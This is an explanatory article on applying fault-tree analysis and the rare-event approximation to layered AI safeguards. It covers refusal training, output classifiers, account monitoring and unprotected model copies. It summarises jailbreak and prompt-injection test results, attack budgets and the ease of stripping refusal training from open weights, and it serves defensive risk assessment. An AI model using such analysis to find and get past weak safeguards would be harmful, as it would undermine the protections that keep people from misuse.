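# The rare-event approximation when AI safeguards are likely to fail

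## Fault trees, minimal cut sets and the rare-event approximation

The rare-event approximation is a shortcut for estimating how likely an accident is. An analyst lists the combinations of failures that would cause the accident and adds up their probabilities. Analysts of nuclear power plants use it routinely, and it is usually very accurate for their work because the pumps, valves and generators in a plant seldom fail. It becomes less accurate as failures become more likely. This is a problem for anyone applying it to the safeguards around an artificial intelligence (AI) model, because an attacker who can keep trying may defeat a safeguard more often than not.

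The list of combinations comes from a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome and traces it back to the failures that could produce it. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the method to 1961, when engineers used it to look for faults in a missile launch control system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) places the start of probabilistic risk assessment in the nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Fault trees are part of this wider discipline, also known as probabilistic safety assessment. In 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its own fault tree handbook, which engineers in many other fields later used.

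### A small fault tree

Suppose a company offers an AI model to the public, and an attacker wants the model's help with something harmful. Four things can go wrong from the company's point of view:

- **R**, refusal training fails. The company has trained the model to decline harmful requests, and the attacker finds a way of asking that gets an answer anyway. Probability 0.9.
- **C**, the output classifier fails. A second model checks each answer and should block the harmful ones, but some get through. Probability 0.4.
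- **M**, account monitoring fails. The company does not find and close the attacker's account in time. Probability 0.7.
- **W**, an unprotected copy of the model is reachable. The attacker gets hold of a copy, perhaps a stolen one, that has none of these safeguards. Probability 0.05.

These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow and don't describe any real product. Each is the probability for a whole campaign, meaning all the attempts one determined attacker makes towards one harmful goal. A probability of 0.9 for R therefore means that nine in ten campaigns get past the refusal training at some point, not that nine in ten prompts do.

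The way the failures combine is also a stipulation. In this company's set-up the classifier only delays an attacker who has got past the refusal training, and the monitoring team needs that delay to find the account and close it. If either the classifier or the monitoring fails, the other is not enough. Harm therefore occurs if W happens, or if R happens together with at least one of C and M. As a fault tree:

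```
Harm occurs  (OR)
├── W   unprotected copy reachable
└── Safeguards defeated  (AND)
    ├── R   refusal training fails
    └── Back-up fails  (OR)
        ├── C   output classifier fails
        └── M   account monitoring fails
```

The harm at the top of the tree is the top event. The four lettered failures are basic events, which the analyst assigns probabilities and does not break down further. How far to break failures down is a practical choice. According to the glossary of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a basic event is at the finest level of detail that the available data can support. An analyst could usefully split R into several events only with good records of how attackers get past refusal training.

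Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

A cut set is any set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. The example has four basic events and so sixteen possible combinations, including the one in which nothing fails. Eleven of the sixteen cause harm, but most of those include events that aren't needed to cause it. For example, R, C and W together cause harm, but W alone would be enough. A minimal cut set is a cut set that would no longer cause the top event if any event were removed from it. The NRC illustrates how much this shortens the list with a plant that has two pump systems, one that fails if any of three pumps fails and another that fails if either of two pumps does. Twenty-one combinations of pump failures bring down both systems, but only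 six are minimal, each a pair with one pump from each system.

Jahanian works through a mechanical method for finding the minimal cut sets, usually called MOCUS. The analyst starts with the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an OR gate go on separate lines, because any one of them is enough to cause the output. The inputs of an AND gate stay together on one line, because the output needs them all. In the example, the top gate gives two lines, one with W and one with "safeguards defeated". The second line becomes R together with "back-up fails", which then splits into two lines, R with C and R with M. Finally, the analyst removes any line that contains every event in another line. No line does so here, so the three minimal cut sets are {R, C}, {R, M} and {W}.

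To calculate the probability of each minimal cut set, we assume that the events in it are independent. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, and the probability that independent events all happen is the product of their probabilities. {R, C} then has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, {R, M} has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and {W} has probability 0.05. Independence is a strong assumption for safeguards that face the same attacker, and if their failures tend to occur together, the products are too low.

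### Why nuclear analysts add the cut sets

The rare-event approximation takes the probability of the top event to be the sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. If K₁, K₂, … Kₙ are the minimal cut sets, then

P(top event) ≈ P(K₁) + P(K₂) + … + P(Kₙ)

and for the example

P(harm) ≈ P(R)P(C) + P(R)P(M) + P(W).

This is an approximation because cut sets can occur together. For any two events A and B, the probability that at least one happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and the sum omits the last term. A campaign in which R, C and M all fail contains both {R, C} and {R, M}, so the sum counts it twice. Double counting can only raise the total, so the sum is an upper bound on the true probability. Jahanian describes it as the most conservative of the bounds in common use.

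Nuclear analysts had good reasons to accept this. Their models are very large. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention fault trees with more than a million minimal cut sets. Correcting a sum of a million terms for double counting means subtracting a term for each of about half a trillion pairs of cut sets, then adding back a term for every set of three, and so on. The uncorrected sum needs only one pass through the list of cut sets. Analysts also want the list because it shows them which combinations of failures matter most and where a change to the design would help.

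The other reason is that component failures are rare, so the approximation needs almost no correction. The main worked example in Jahanian is an automatic shutdown function with three sensors, a logic solver, a relay and two valves. The valves are the least reliable parts, each with a probability of about 0.0066 of being out of action when needed. The tree has seven minimal cut sets, whose probabilities add up to about 0.000045. The exact answer is lower than this sum by less than one part in ten thousand, far less than the uncertainty in any of the failure rates used in the calculation. The small error is an overestimate, which a safety engineer would usually prefer to an underestimate.

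The simple sum therefore became the default. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, found that almost all the tools available for this kind of nuclear model used minimal cut sets and the rare-event approximation. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that fault tree software often uses the sum as its standard method, whether or not the user has considered it.

The approximation is guaranteed to err on the high side only if the analyst adds up all the cut sets. Software for large models drops those with probabilities below some cut-off, for instance one in a trillion, which lowers the total. Epstein and Rauzy imagine a program that keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and ignores a million with 10⁻¹¹ each. The ignored cut sets have ten times the total probability of the ones it keeps. An analyst may not know whether the undershoot from dropping cut sets is larger than the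 overshoot from the approximation. The running example has only three cut sets and needs no cut-off, so its only error is the overshoot.

Published rules of thumb for how rare failures must be for the approximation to be accurate differ by a factor of ten or more. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the sum typically accurate when the probabilities of the basic events are below 0.1, and advise a better method when the sum exceeds 0.1. Epstein and Rauzy put the limit for basic events at about 0.01, and are less confident still when there are many cut sets. *Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the industry research body EPRI (Electric Power Research Institute), describes the double counting in cut-set estimates as very small for failure probabilities below 0.001 and potentially significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets.

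The stricter rules look more prudent. Epstein and Rauzy describe a system with six components that fails when any three of them do, where each component fails with probability 0.1. There are twenty minimal cut sets, each with probability 0.001, so the sum is 0.02, which is 26% higher than the exact value of 0.01585. Lowering the component probability to 0.09, which is inside the NASA manual's limit, still leaves the sum 23% too high, although according to the manual it should be accurate to within 10% in that range. The error is this large because the twenty cut sets share the same six components, and a threshold on the individual probabilities doesn't account for that overlap.

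### The same tree with rare and with likely failures

The same example tree can show both behaviours. In the middle column below, all four probabilities are a hundredth of their stated values, which makes them roughly as small as the valve failure probabilities in the shutdown example. The right-hand column uses the stated values.

| | Rare failures | Stated values |
|---|---|---|
| R, refusal training fails | 0.009 | 0.9 |
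| C, output classifier fails | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| M, account monitoring fails | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| W, unprotected copy reachable | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Cut set {R, C} | 0.000036 | 0.36 |
| Cut set {R, M} | 0.000063 | 0.63 |
| Cut set {W} | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Sum of the cut sets | 0.0005990 | 1.04 |
| Exact probability of harm | 0.0005987 | 0.7511 |
| Overshoot of the sum | 0.05% | 38% |

When failures are rare, the sum of the cut set probabilities is so close to exact that a better method isn't needed. The single-event cut set {W} makes up more than four fifths of the total, which leaves little room for overlap, but even without W the sum would be only 0.26% too high.

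With the stated values, the sum is 1.04, which a reader can recognize as an error because a probability cannot exceed 1. The exact probability is 0.7511, or about three harmful outcomes in every four determined campaigns. Without W in the tree, the sum would be 0.99 and the exact probability 0.738. The sum would be a third too high, but a reader could not tell that from the figure alone.

Replacing any sum above 1 with 1 never understates the risk, but it discards most of the information the analyst wanted. If a company improved its classifier so that C fell from 0.4 to 0.37, the sum would fall from 1.04 to 1.013, but the capped figure would stay at 1.

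### Earthquakes

Nuclear analysts ran into this problem with earthquakes, well before anyone drew a fault tree for an AI model. A pump that fails once in a thousand demands on an ordinary day may be more likely than not to fail when the ground shakes violently, and so may the pump next to it. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026) explain in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* that strong earthquakes are infrequent, but when one happens, many cut sets have a high probability and the same events appear in many of them. The standard sums can then greatly overstate the risk. They also discuss setting the probability of damage to 1 as a fix, but object that this prevents any meaningful comparison between safety measures.

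Measurements on plant models support this. In *A hybrid approach of partially applying BDD for seismic PSA quantification*, Han (2024) used a pilot model with 3,165 basic events to calculate the probability of damage to the reactor core at two strengths of shaking, comparing the usual cut-set methods with a simulation of a billion trials. At moderate shaking, where the components' failure probabilities were around 0.04 or less, the usual methods overestimated the probability of one of the more probable accident sequences by 12%. At strong shaking, where several components had failure probabilities above 0.1, their estimate for the same sequence was 2.7 times the simulated value. Part of that gap arises because the usual methods also simplify the treatment of safety systems that work, not just from adding up cut sets. But both calculations used the same model, with different failure probabilities.

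Analysts have responded by developing better methods of calculation. An early report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Evaluating the effects of seismic events on systems in a nuclear facility*, offered estimates of system failure probabilities to replace the upper bounds that an existing earthquake program produced. Today EPRI's *Seismic Risk Quantification (Task 13)* advises analysts to expect overcounting when many failures are likely and to use software that avoids it. Boufenar and Merrouche (2025), in *Application of Binary Decision Diagram Approach for Fault Tree Quantification*, apply one such method to a research reactor but consider ordinary cut-set methods fully sufficient for most other studies. Earthquake studies are thus the main source of remedies tested on large models.

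Those remedies carry over to AI safeguards because the arithmetic is the same whether R stands for a relay or for refusal training. The inputs are also similar. Earthquake analysts use a component's fragility, which the NRC explains as the probability that it fails given a hazard of a certain intensity, and the 0.9 for refusal training is likewise a probability of failure given a determined campaign. But engineers can test a pump on a shaking table, and the shaking does not adapt to the pump, whereas attackers can adapt to a safeguard.

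## Choosing the failure probability of an AI safeguard

An analyst assessing a real product has to replace the running example's invented probabilities with figures from tests, and published failure rates for AI safeguards range from under 1% to nearly 100%. Some safeguards are much better than others, but much of the variation comes from what the testers counted, how hard they tried, and what else could have prevented a harmful answer. Until the analyst has specified these, a statement like "the refusal training fails with probability 0.05" has no definite meaning and can't go into a fault tree.

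### Prompts, requests and campaigns

A prompt is one message to the model. A request is one thing the attacker wants from the model, and the attacker may word it in many different prompts. A campaign may take several requests.

The same test results can give very different failure rates per attempt and per request. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attacks on two models from the AI company Anthropic, covering 7,826 harmful requests, so the testers had many attempts per request. In a smaller hypothetical test with 25 attempts at each request, if exactly one attempt per request succeeded, the safeguard would fail on 4% of attempts and 100% of requests. Its developer could truthfully publish either figure.

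The top event determines the unit to use, which is the campaign in the running example. The analyst then has to state how many requests the attacker needs the model to answer, whether any one of them would be enough, and how many attempts the attacker makes before giving up. Good data on this may not exist, but guessing is still better than leaving these assumptions out, because a reviewer can disagree with a stated guess.

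The analyst also has to decide what counts as a failure. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or useless to a novice. A tester who counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure will therefore report a higher failure rate than one who counts only answers that would help the attacker.

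Graders disagree even when the definition of failure is fixed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around an older open model, Vicuna-7B, and used other AI models to judge whether each answer was harmful. A human annotator reviewed 618 of the answers, most of them hard to judge, and counted 494 successful attacks, while the automated graders had counted 402. Using the human labels raised the measured failure rates by up to six percentage points.

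### From one attempt to a campaign

Suppose a test finds that 5% of attempts get past the refusal training. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and attempts are independent, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The campaign figure is the probability that they don't all fail:

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard stops each attempt with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 60 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.954. Sixty attempts is a modest number for someone typing by hand, and even more so for software.

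Multiplying the per-attempt success rate p by the number of attempts n gives a good estimate of a campaign's probability of success only when np is small. This is the rare-event approximation applied inside a single basic event, because the campaign succeeds if any attempt succeeds and np is the sum of the attempts' probabilities. For 60 attempts, the estimate works at a one-in-a-million rate, but at p = 0.05 it gives 3, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

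The exact formula can also mislead, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that half of all harmful requests succeed with probability 0.1 per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is still 0.05, so a test that reported only the average would give the same result as if every request had a 0.05 chance. But an attacker who needs one particular answer has a 0.998 chance of getting it in 60 attempts if the request is vulnerable and no chance if it isn't. The average over campaigns is about 0.50, and further attempts cannot raise it above that.

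| Attempts | np | Every request at 0.05 | Half at 0.1, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.226 | 0.205 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.642 | 0.439 |
| 60 | 3.00 | 0.954 | 0.499 |
| 200 | 10.00 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

This error always goes in the same direction. The campaign probability rises more and more slowly as p increases, so its average over easy and hard requests is at most the value calculated from the average p. An analyst who puts an average rate into the formula will overstate the risk from an attacker who sticks to one request.

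An attacker may try more than one request. If many different requests would serve the same goal and the attacker tries a new one each time, each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, and 0.954 is correct after all. If the goal requires answers to five separate requests, with 60 attempts at each, the campaign probability is 0.954⁵ = 0.79 when all requests are equally vulnerable and only 0.03 when half of them are impossible. Both figures treat the five requests as independent draws. The description of the campaign therefore has to include how many answers the attacker needs.

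Real requests differ a lot in difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeatedly tried the same 100 harmful requests with different safeguards in place, and fitted a statistical model that gave each request its own level of difficulty. The choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded on Vicuna, and 50% on Llama-2, which refuses more readily. If attacks on Vicuna succeed half the time for one request, they would succeed about 6% of the time for a request one standard deviation harder, and about 94% of the time for one that much easier.

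The formula can also give too low an estimate, because it keeps p constant. A person who studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt can raise p during the campaign. The formula is therefore not a reliable upper bound, even though uneven requests make its estimate too high.

It is better to measure campaigns directly, by giving a test attacker a fixed number of attempts and recording whether any of them succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests of this kind. In one, the attacker can respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Another, by the testing company Gray Swan, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over a model that is working for someone else. The estimated chance of at least one success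 in 15 attempts, averaged over the behaviours tested, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those figures are for 15 attempts, so an analyst interested in 60 has to extrapolate. If every behaviour is equally vulnerable, Astra's 8.5% grows to 1 − 0.915⁴, or about 30%. If all the successes come from a few behaviours for which the attack always succeeds within 15 attempts, the figure stays at 8.5%. The true figure should be somewhere between, if the attacker doesn't learn from earlier attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same reasoning gives a range of 27% to 72%.

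The number of attempts has to be the same for every event in the tree, and this matters most for account monitoring. More attempts give the attacker more chances to get past the refusal training, but they also give the company more chances to notice. Suppose the example's 0.9 for R and 0.7 for M both describe campaigns of 60 attempts, and that each attempt has a constant, independent chance of succeeding and of exposing the account. Those chances are about 3.8% and 0.6% per attempt. Doubling the campaign to 120 attempts raises R to 0.99 and lowers M to 0.49. An analyst who took R from a long test and M from records of short campaigns would be combining probabilities for campaigns of different lengths.

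### The attacker's skill and budget

The attacker's effect is easiest to see when everything else stays fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave Vicuna the same 100 requests in four ways: as plain requests, with one fixed attack prepared in advance, and with two automated searches that looked for a separate attack for each request. Search A typically examined 720 candidate prompts per request, and search B examined only 24. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

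| Safeguard | Plain request | Fixed attack | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Filter for unusual text | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Guard model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The top row gives the failure rate of the model's own tendency to refuse, without added safeguards. This rate rises from 0.07 to 0.74 as the attacker gets better. The table includes three of the seven added safeguards. Six of the seven did little against search A, leaving its success rate between 0.65 and 0.75. The exception was the guard model, a separate AI model that classifies prompts and answers. Of the safeguards tested, it is the most similar to the output classifier in the running example.

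The guard's estimated failure probability of 0.03 comes from 300 attempts with search A and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.06. Search B got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the budget, so a bigger budget can't explain the difference. The interval didn't indicate that such a rate was possible because it covers only random variation in repeated tests with search A. If the researchers had stopped after search A, an analyst relying on their work would have entered a value for C that was too low by a factor of six.

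The filter let through none of the fixed attacks, but entering zero in the fault tree would remove every cut set that contains the filter's failure. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The fixed attack was the same in every repetition, so there were only 100 distinct trials and the limit is about 3%. That limit applies only to the fixed attack, and Search A got past the same filter 72% of the time.

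Putting 0.74 into the repeated-attempt formula would also be a mistake. Search A examined hundreds of candidates before choosing the prompt that produced this result, so 0.74 is already the per-request rate for a persistent attacker. Raising the corresponding survival rate to the power of 60 would count the persistence twice.

For current commercial models, testers more often report the effort needed to break a safeguard than its failure rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports tests of four leading models in July 2026. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that automatically combines known attack techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts under the same conditions for each model. It estimated how much an attacker with this toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards,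 and FAR.AI calls it universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cyberattacks.

Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every field tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

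To convert the cost of breaking a safeguard into a failure probability, the analyst must estimate how much attackers will spend. If 95% of determined attackers would spend at least $300, a safeguard that costs $300 to break fails in about 95% of campaigns. For the two stronger models, the probability is at most the share of attackers who would spend more than $14,000, but only if they attack in the way FAR.AI did. FAR.AI considers its figures optimistic because they are based on a low-effort attacker. For some models, real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

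There are two other reasons to expect a lower price in practice. An attacker with one goal doesn't need a technique that works on three quarters of a whole field, and copying a technique costs much less than finding one. Some techniques that worked in the test used parts that, according to FAR.AI, a person could find on public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort in expert time instead. Its staff pose as attackers, and by the December 2025 report they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness that got it to answer requests about biological misuse. For another, released six months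 later, the same task took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

These results are compatible with FAR.AI's. The Institute used skilled people to test models released up to October 2025, while FAR.AI used an automated toolkit on newer models. The Institute's evidence supports a failure probability close to 1 for the systems it tested when the attacker is an expert with a free day. The same systems could have a much lower failure probability against a casual attacker, since the Institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours.

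Biological misuse is also one of the fields that companies defend most heavily. The Institute often found the same model's safeguards much easier to get past for other kinds of harmful request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, likewise says that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse, and contrasts this with other categories. A failure probability from one field shouldn't be used in a fault tree for another.

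### The other safeguards in place

A test can target either the model alone or the whole product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so their failure rates were 8.5% and 41%. Astra's result in the prompt injection test was also 8.5%, but this is a coincidence, since that test measured something else. The company's system card says that its jailbreak tests target the main model alone, without the classifiers that run in production. It also says that the fixed prompts came from attackers targeting earlier models, so those models do worse on them than they would on ordinary traffic.

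GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. A model can therefore fail 41% of the time in one careful test and show no universal jailbreak in another. The tests used different attacks, which may explain some of the contrast, but the defences also differed. FAR.AI set out to test all the safeguards a developer builds around a model, including filters and monitors.

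In the running example, R should come from a test of the model alone. If the analyst took R from a test of the whole product and multiplied it by C, they would count the classifier twice and the estimate would be too low. If only a whole-product figure exists, the tree should have a single basic event for the combined safeguards that the test covered.

C needs a different kind of test, because the classifier only matters when the refusal training has already failed. The right question is how often the classifier misses answers that an attacker has actually managed to get from the model. Rates measured on all attack traffic can mislead badly. In the experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed on Llama-2, one detector blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, or 64%. An analyst might take this to mean a failure probability of 0.36. But nearly all the prompts that it blocked would have failed anyway, and the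 detector made almost no difference to which attacks succeeded. For the cut set {R, C}, its failure probability was close to 1. (Using a single value of C whatever happens to R also relies on the independence assumption.)

A classifier's record against one known attack is not enough either. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks a particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. A failure rate below 1% is good for that technique, but a determined attacker who finds it blocked will try something else.

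The same model can also have different safeguards for different users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A failure probability measured on Fable doesn't apply to Mythos, and an analyst studying Fable should check whether an attacker could use an approved Mythos account. If so, that route needs its own basic event. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so R for Astra depends on whether OpenAI has put the attacker's account in that group.

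Settings also change over time. Anthropic says its classifiers block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Widening the margin should lower C but block more legitimate users. A test result should therefore include its date and the product version, and the analyst should look for a newer result after each release.

### Values for the four events

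With these points settled, the entry for R might read: "the probability that an attacker with public tools and no specialist skill, making up to 60 attempts, gets at least one usable answer from the model itself, with no classifier running, as of November 2026." This is clumsy, but a reviewer can check it against a test.

OpenAI's published average of 8.5% is consistent with very different campaign figures. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 26 attempts would be enough to bring the campaign figure to 0.9, the value in the example. If instead the failures all came from requests that always succeed, the figure for an attacker with one fixed request would be 0.085, however many attempts the attacker made. Results for each request could distinguish these cases, and an analyst with access to the developer should ask for them.

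For C, the guard model's measured failure rates were 0.03 and 0.19 against two automated searches on an old model. The example uses a higher value, 0.4, which is reasonable for a determined person who can adapt over a whole campaign, but no test cited here establishes that exact value.

None of these tests gives a failure rate for account monitoring. To estimate M, a company could stage campaigns from accounts that its monitoring team doesn't know about and count how many finish before the team closes the accounts. Twenty such exercises would give only a rough figure, but they would measure monitoring failures directly.

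W depends more on where copies of the model are than on the attacker's persistence. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusal training from such models, and that users can switch off any additional monitoring. W is then close to 1, and the other three events hardly matter.

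Depending on the safeguard and the attacker, a defensible failure probability can thus be anywhere from a few per cent to nearly 1. The low end fits a good classifier facing an attack it was built for, and the high end fits almost any safeguard facing a skilled person with enough time. When the evidence doesn't settle the value, the analyst should calculate the result for a range of values. In the running example, raising R from 0.1 to 0.9 with the other inputs fixed raises the exact probability of harm from 0.13 to 0.75.

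## How far summed cut-set probabilities overshoot

In the running example, the cut-set probabilities add up to 1.04, while the exact probability of harm is 0.7511. The whole difference comes from double counting. The inclusion-exclusion formula removes it by adding the probabilities of the cut sets, subtracting the probability that each pair occurs together, adding back the probability that each group of three occurs together, and continuing with alternating signs up to the group that contains every cut set.

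Two cut sets occur together when every basic event in either of them happens. The analyst therefore multiplies the probabilities of those events, counting each event once even if it is in both cut sets.

| Cut sets occurring together | Events needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {R, C} and {R, M} | R, C, M | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.2520 |
| {R, C} and {W} | R, C, W | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0180 |
| {R, M} and {W} | R, M, W | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0315 |
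| All three | R, C, M, W | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0126 |

The three pairs add up to 0.3015, so

P(harm) = 1.04 − 0.3015 + 0.0126 = 0.7511.

Sorting campaigns by how many cut sets occur in them also shows this. A correct calculation counts every harmful campaign once. The last three columns show how many times each stage of the formula counts it.

| Cut sets that occur | Share of campaigns | Sum only | After subtracting pairs | After adding the triple |
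|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2489 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.4748 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 0.2637 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 0.0126 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is the average number of cut sets that occur per campaign, so it can exceed 1. Dividing it by the probability of harm gives the average number in a harmful campaign, 1.04 / 0.7511 = 1.38, so the sum overshoots by 38%. An analyst can therefore guess the size of the error before calculating anything, by asking how many cut sets would typically be present when harm occurs. In a power plant under ordinary conditions, that number is almost always one, so the overshoot is small.

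### Stopping the formula early

Stopping inclusion-exclusion partway gives a bound on the exact probability, called a Bonferroni bound. It is an upper bound if the last step was an addition and a lower bound if it was a subtraction. In the example, the first bound is 1.04 and the second is 1.04 − 0.3015 = 0.7385.

The second figure is a lower bound because it never counts a campaign more than once. If j cut sets occur in a campaign, the sum counts it j times, and subtracting the pairs removes it j(j − 1)/2 times. The net count is 1 when j is 1 or 2, 0 when j is 3 and −2 when j is 4, so it never exceeds the correct count of 1. Here the count is wrong only for campaigns in which all three cut sets occur, so 0.7385 is too low by exactly their probability, 0.0126.

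These bounds hold even if the basic events are dependent, as long as the probabilities of each cut set and each pair of cut sets are correct.

### The min-cut upper bound

Most nuclear software offers a second shortcut that costs hardly more than the sum. If the cut sets were independent of each other, the probability that none of them occurs would be the product of the probabilities that each one doesn't. The min-cut upper bound is 1 minus that product:

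P(top event) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(K₁)) × (1 − P(K₂)) × … × (1 − P(Kₙ))

For the example, this bound is 1 − 0.64 × 0.37 × 0.95 = 0.775, only 3.2% above the exact value. Jahanian, who credits the bound to Esary and Proschan, shows that it is never higher than the sum of the cut-set probabilities. The bound also can't exceed 1.

The bound is still too high because {R, C} and {R, M} share an event. If {R, C} has occurred, the refusal training has failed, and the probability of {R, M} rises from 0.63 to 0.7. The two cut sets therefore occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The bound uses 0.36 × 0.63 = 0.2268 for the probability that both occur, but the actual probability is 0.252. Bäckström and colleagues derive the same inequality for the simpler case of a group of cut sets combined with a single-event cut set whose event makes the group more likely to occur.

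Multiplying 0.36 by 0.63 uses R's probability of 0.9 twice, so the bound removes only 0.9 of the double counting between these two cut sets. For any pair, it removes a fraction equal to the product of their shared events' probabilities. It therefore corrects most of the overlap when the shared event is likely, and almost none when the shared event is rare.

Jahanian gives a tighter version for trees in which some event belongs to every cut set. The analyst takes that event out, applies the bound to what is left, and multiplies the result by the event's probability. The method doesn't fit the whole example, because R isn't in {W}, but it fits the cut sets that contain R. Without R, C and M give 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.738. Combining this with W gives 1 − 0.262 × 0.95 = 0.7511. This result is exact because no event is repeated once R is taken out.

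According to Jahanian, some tools use the name of the original bound for the tighter version, so a reviewer should check which calculation a program performs. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer's *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms* (2018) reports that the min-cut upper bound gave the exact answer, 0.30368, for a small tree. In that tree, the top event occurs if C occurs, or if at least one of A₁ and A₂ and at least one of B₁ and B₂ occur, and every event has probability 0.2. The ordinary formula applied to the tree's five minimal cut sets gives 0.3205, which is 5.5% too high. Their software may have grouped the A events and the B events first, so the result doesn't show that the bound is exact for trees without successes in them.

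### Ten classifiers behind one refusal

The error grows with the number of routes to harm. Suppose the company runs a separate output classifier for each of ten languages, and each fails independently with probability 0.4. An attacker who has got past the refusal training can ask for the answer in any of these languages, so one failed classifier is enough. Leaving M and W aside, there are ten minimal cut sets, {R, C₁} to {R, C₁₀}, each with probability 0.36. With n languages, the exact probability of harm is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ).

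| Languages | Sum | Min-cut upper bound | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.590 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.738 | 0.706 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.893 | 0.830 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 0.988 | 0.895 |

The probability of harm cannot exceed 0.9, however many languages the company adds, because every route to harm requires R. The sum exceeds 0.9 once there are three languages, and the min-cut upper bound exceeds it by the time there are ten.

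When harm is likely, a small relative error in the probability of harm can produce a large relative error in the probability of avoiding it. Here the bound of 0.988 is only about 10% above the exact value of 0.895. But a company may care more about how many campaigns its safeguards stop, and the bound implies about one in 87 when the exact answer is more than one in ten.

The Bonferroni bounds do badly here. The joint probabilities of the 45 pairs of cut sets sum to 6.48, so the first lower bound is 3.6 − 6.48 = −2.88. Adding back the groups of three gives an upper bound of 4.03, which is worse than the plain sum. The next three bounds are −0.81, 1.52 and 0.74, and the upper bound first drops below 1 at the seventh step, where it is 0.92. *Approximate Evaluation Method for the Probability of the Union of Independent Events* (2025) likewise cautions that using only a few terms can produce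 a computed probability greater than one when the events are very likely.

This example also shows a mistake in Jahanian's argument that the sum is an upper bound. Jahanian argues that each total in the formula is no larger than the one before it. That is true in the running example, where the totals are 1.04, 0.3015 and 0.0126, but here the first three are 3.6, 6.48 and 6.91. The sum is still an upper bound because it counts every harmful campaign at least once.

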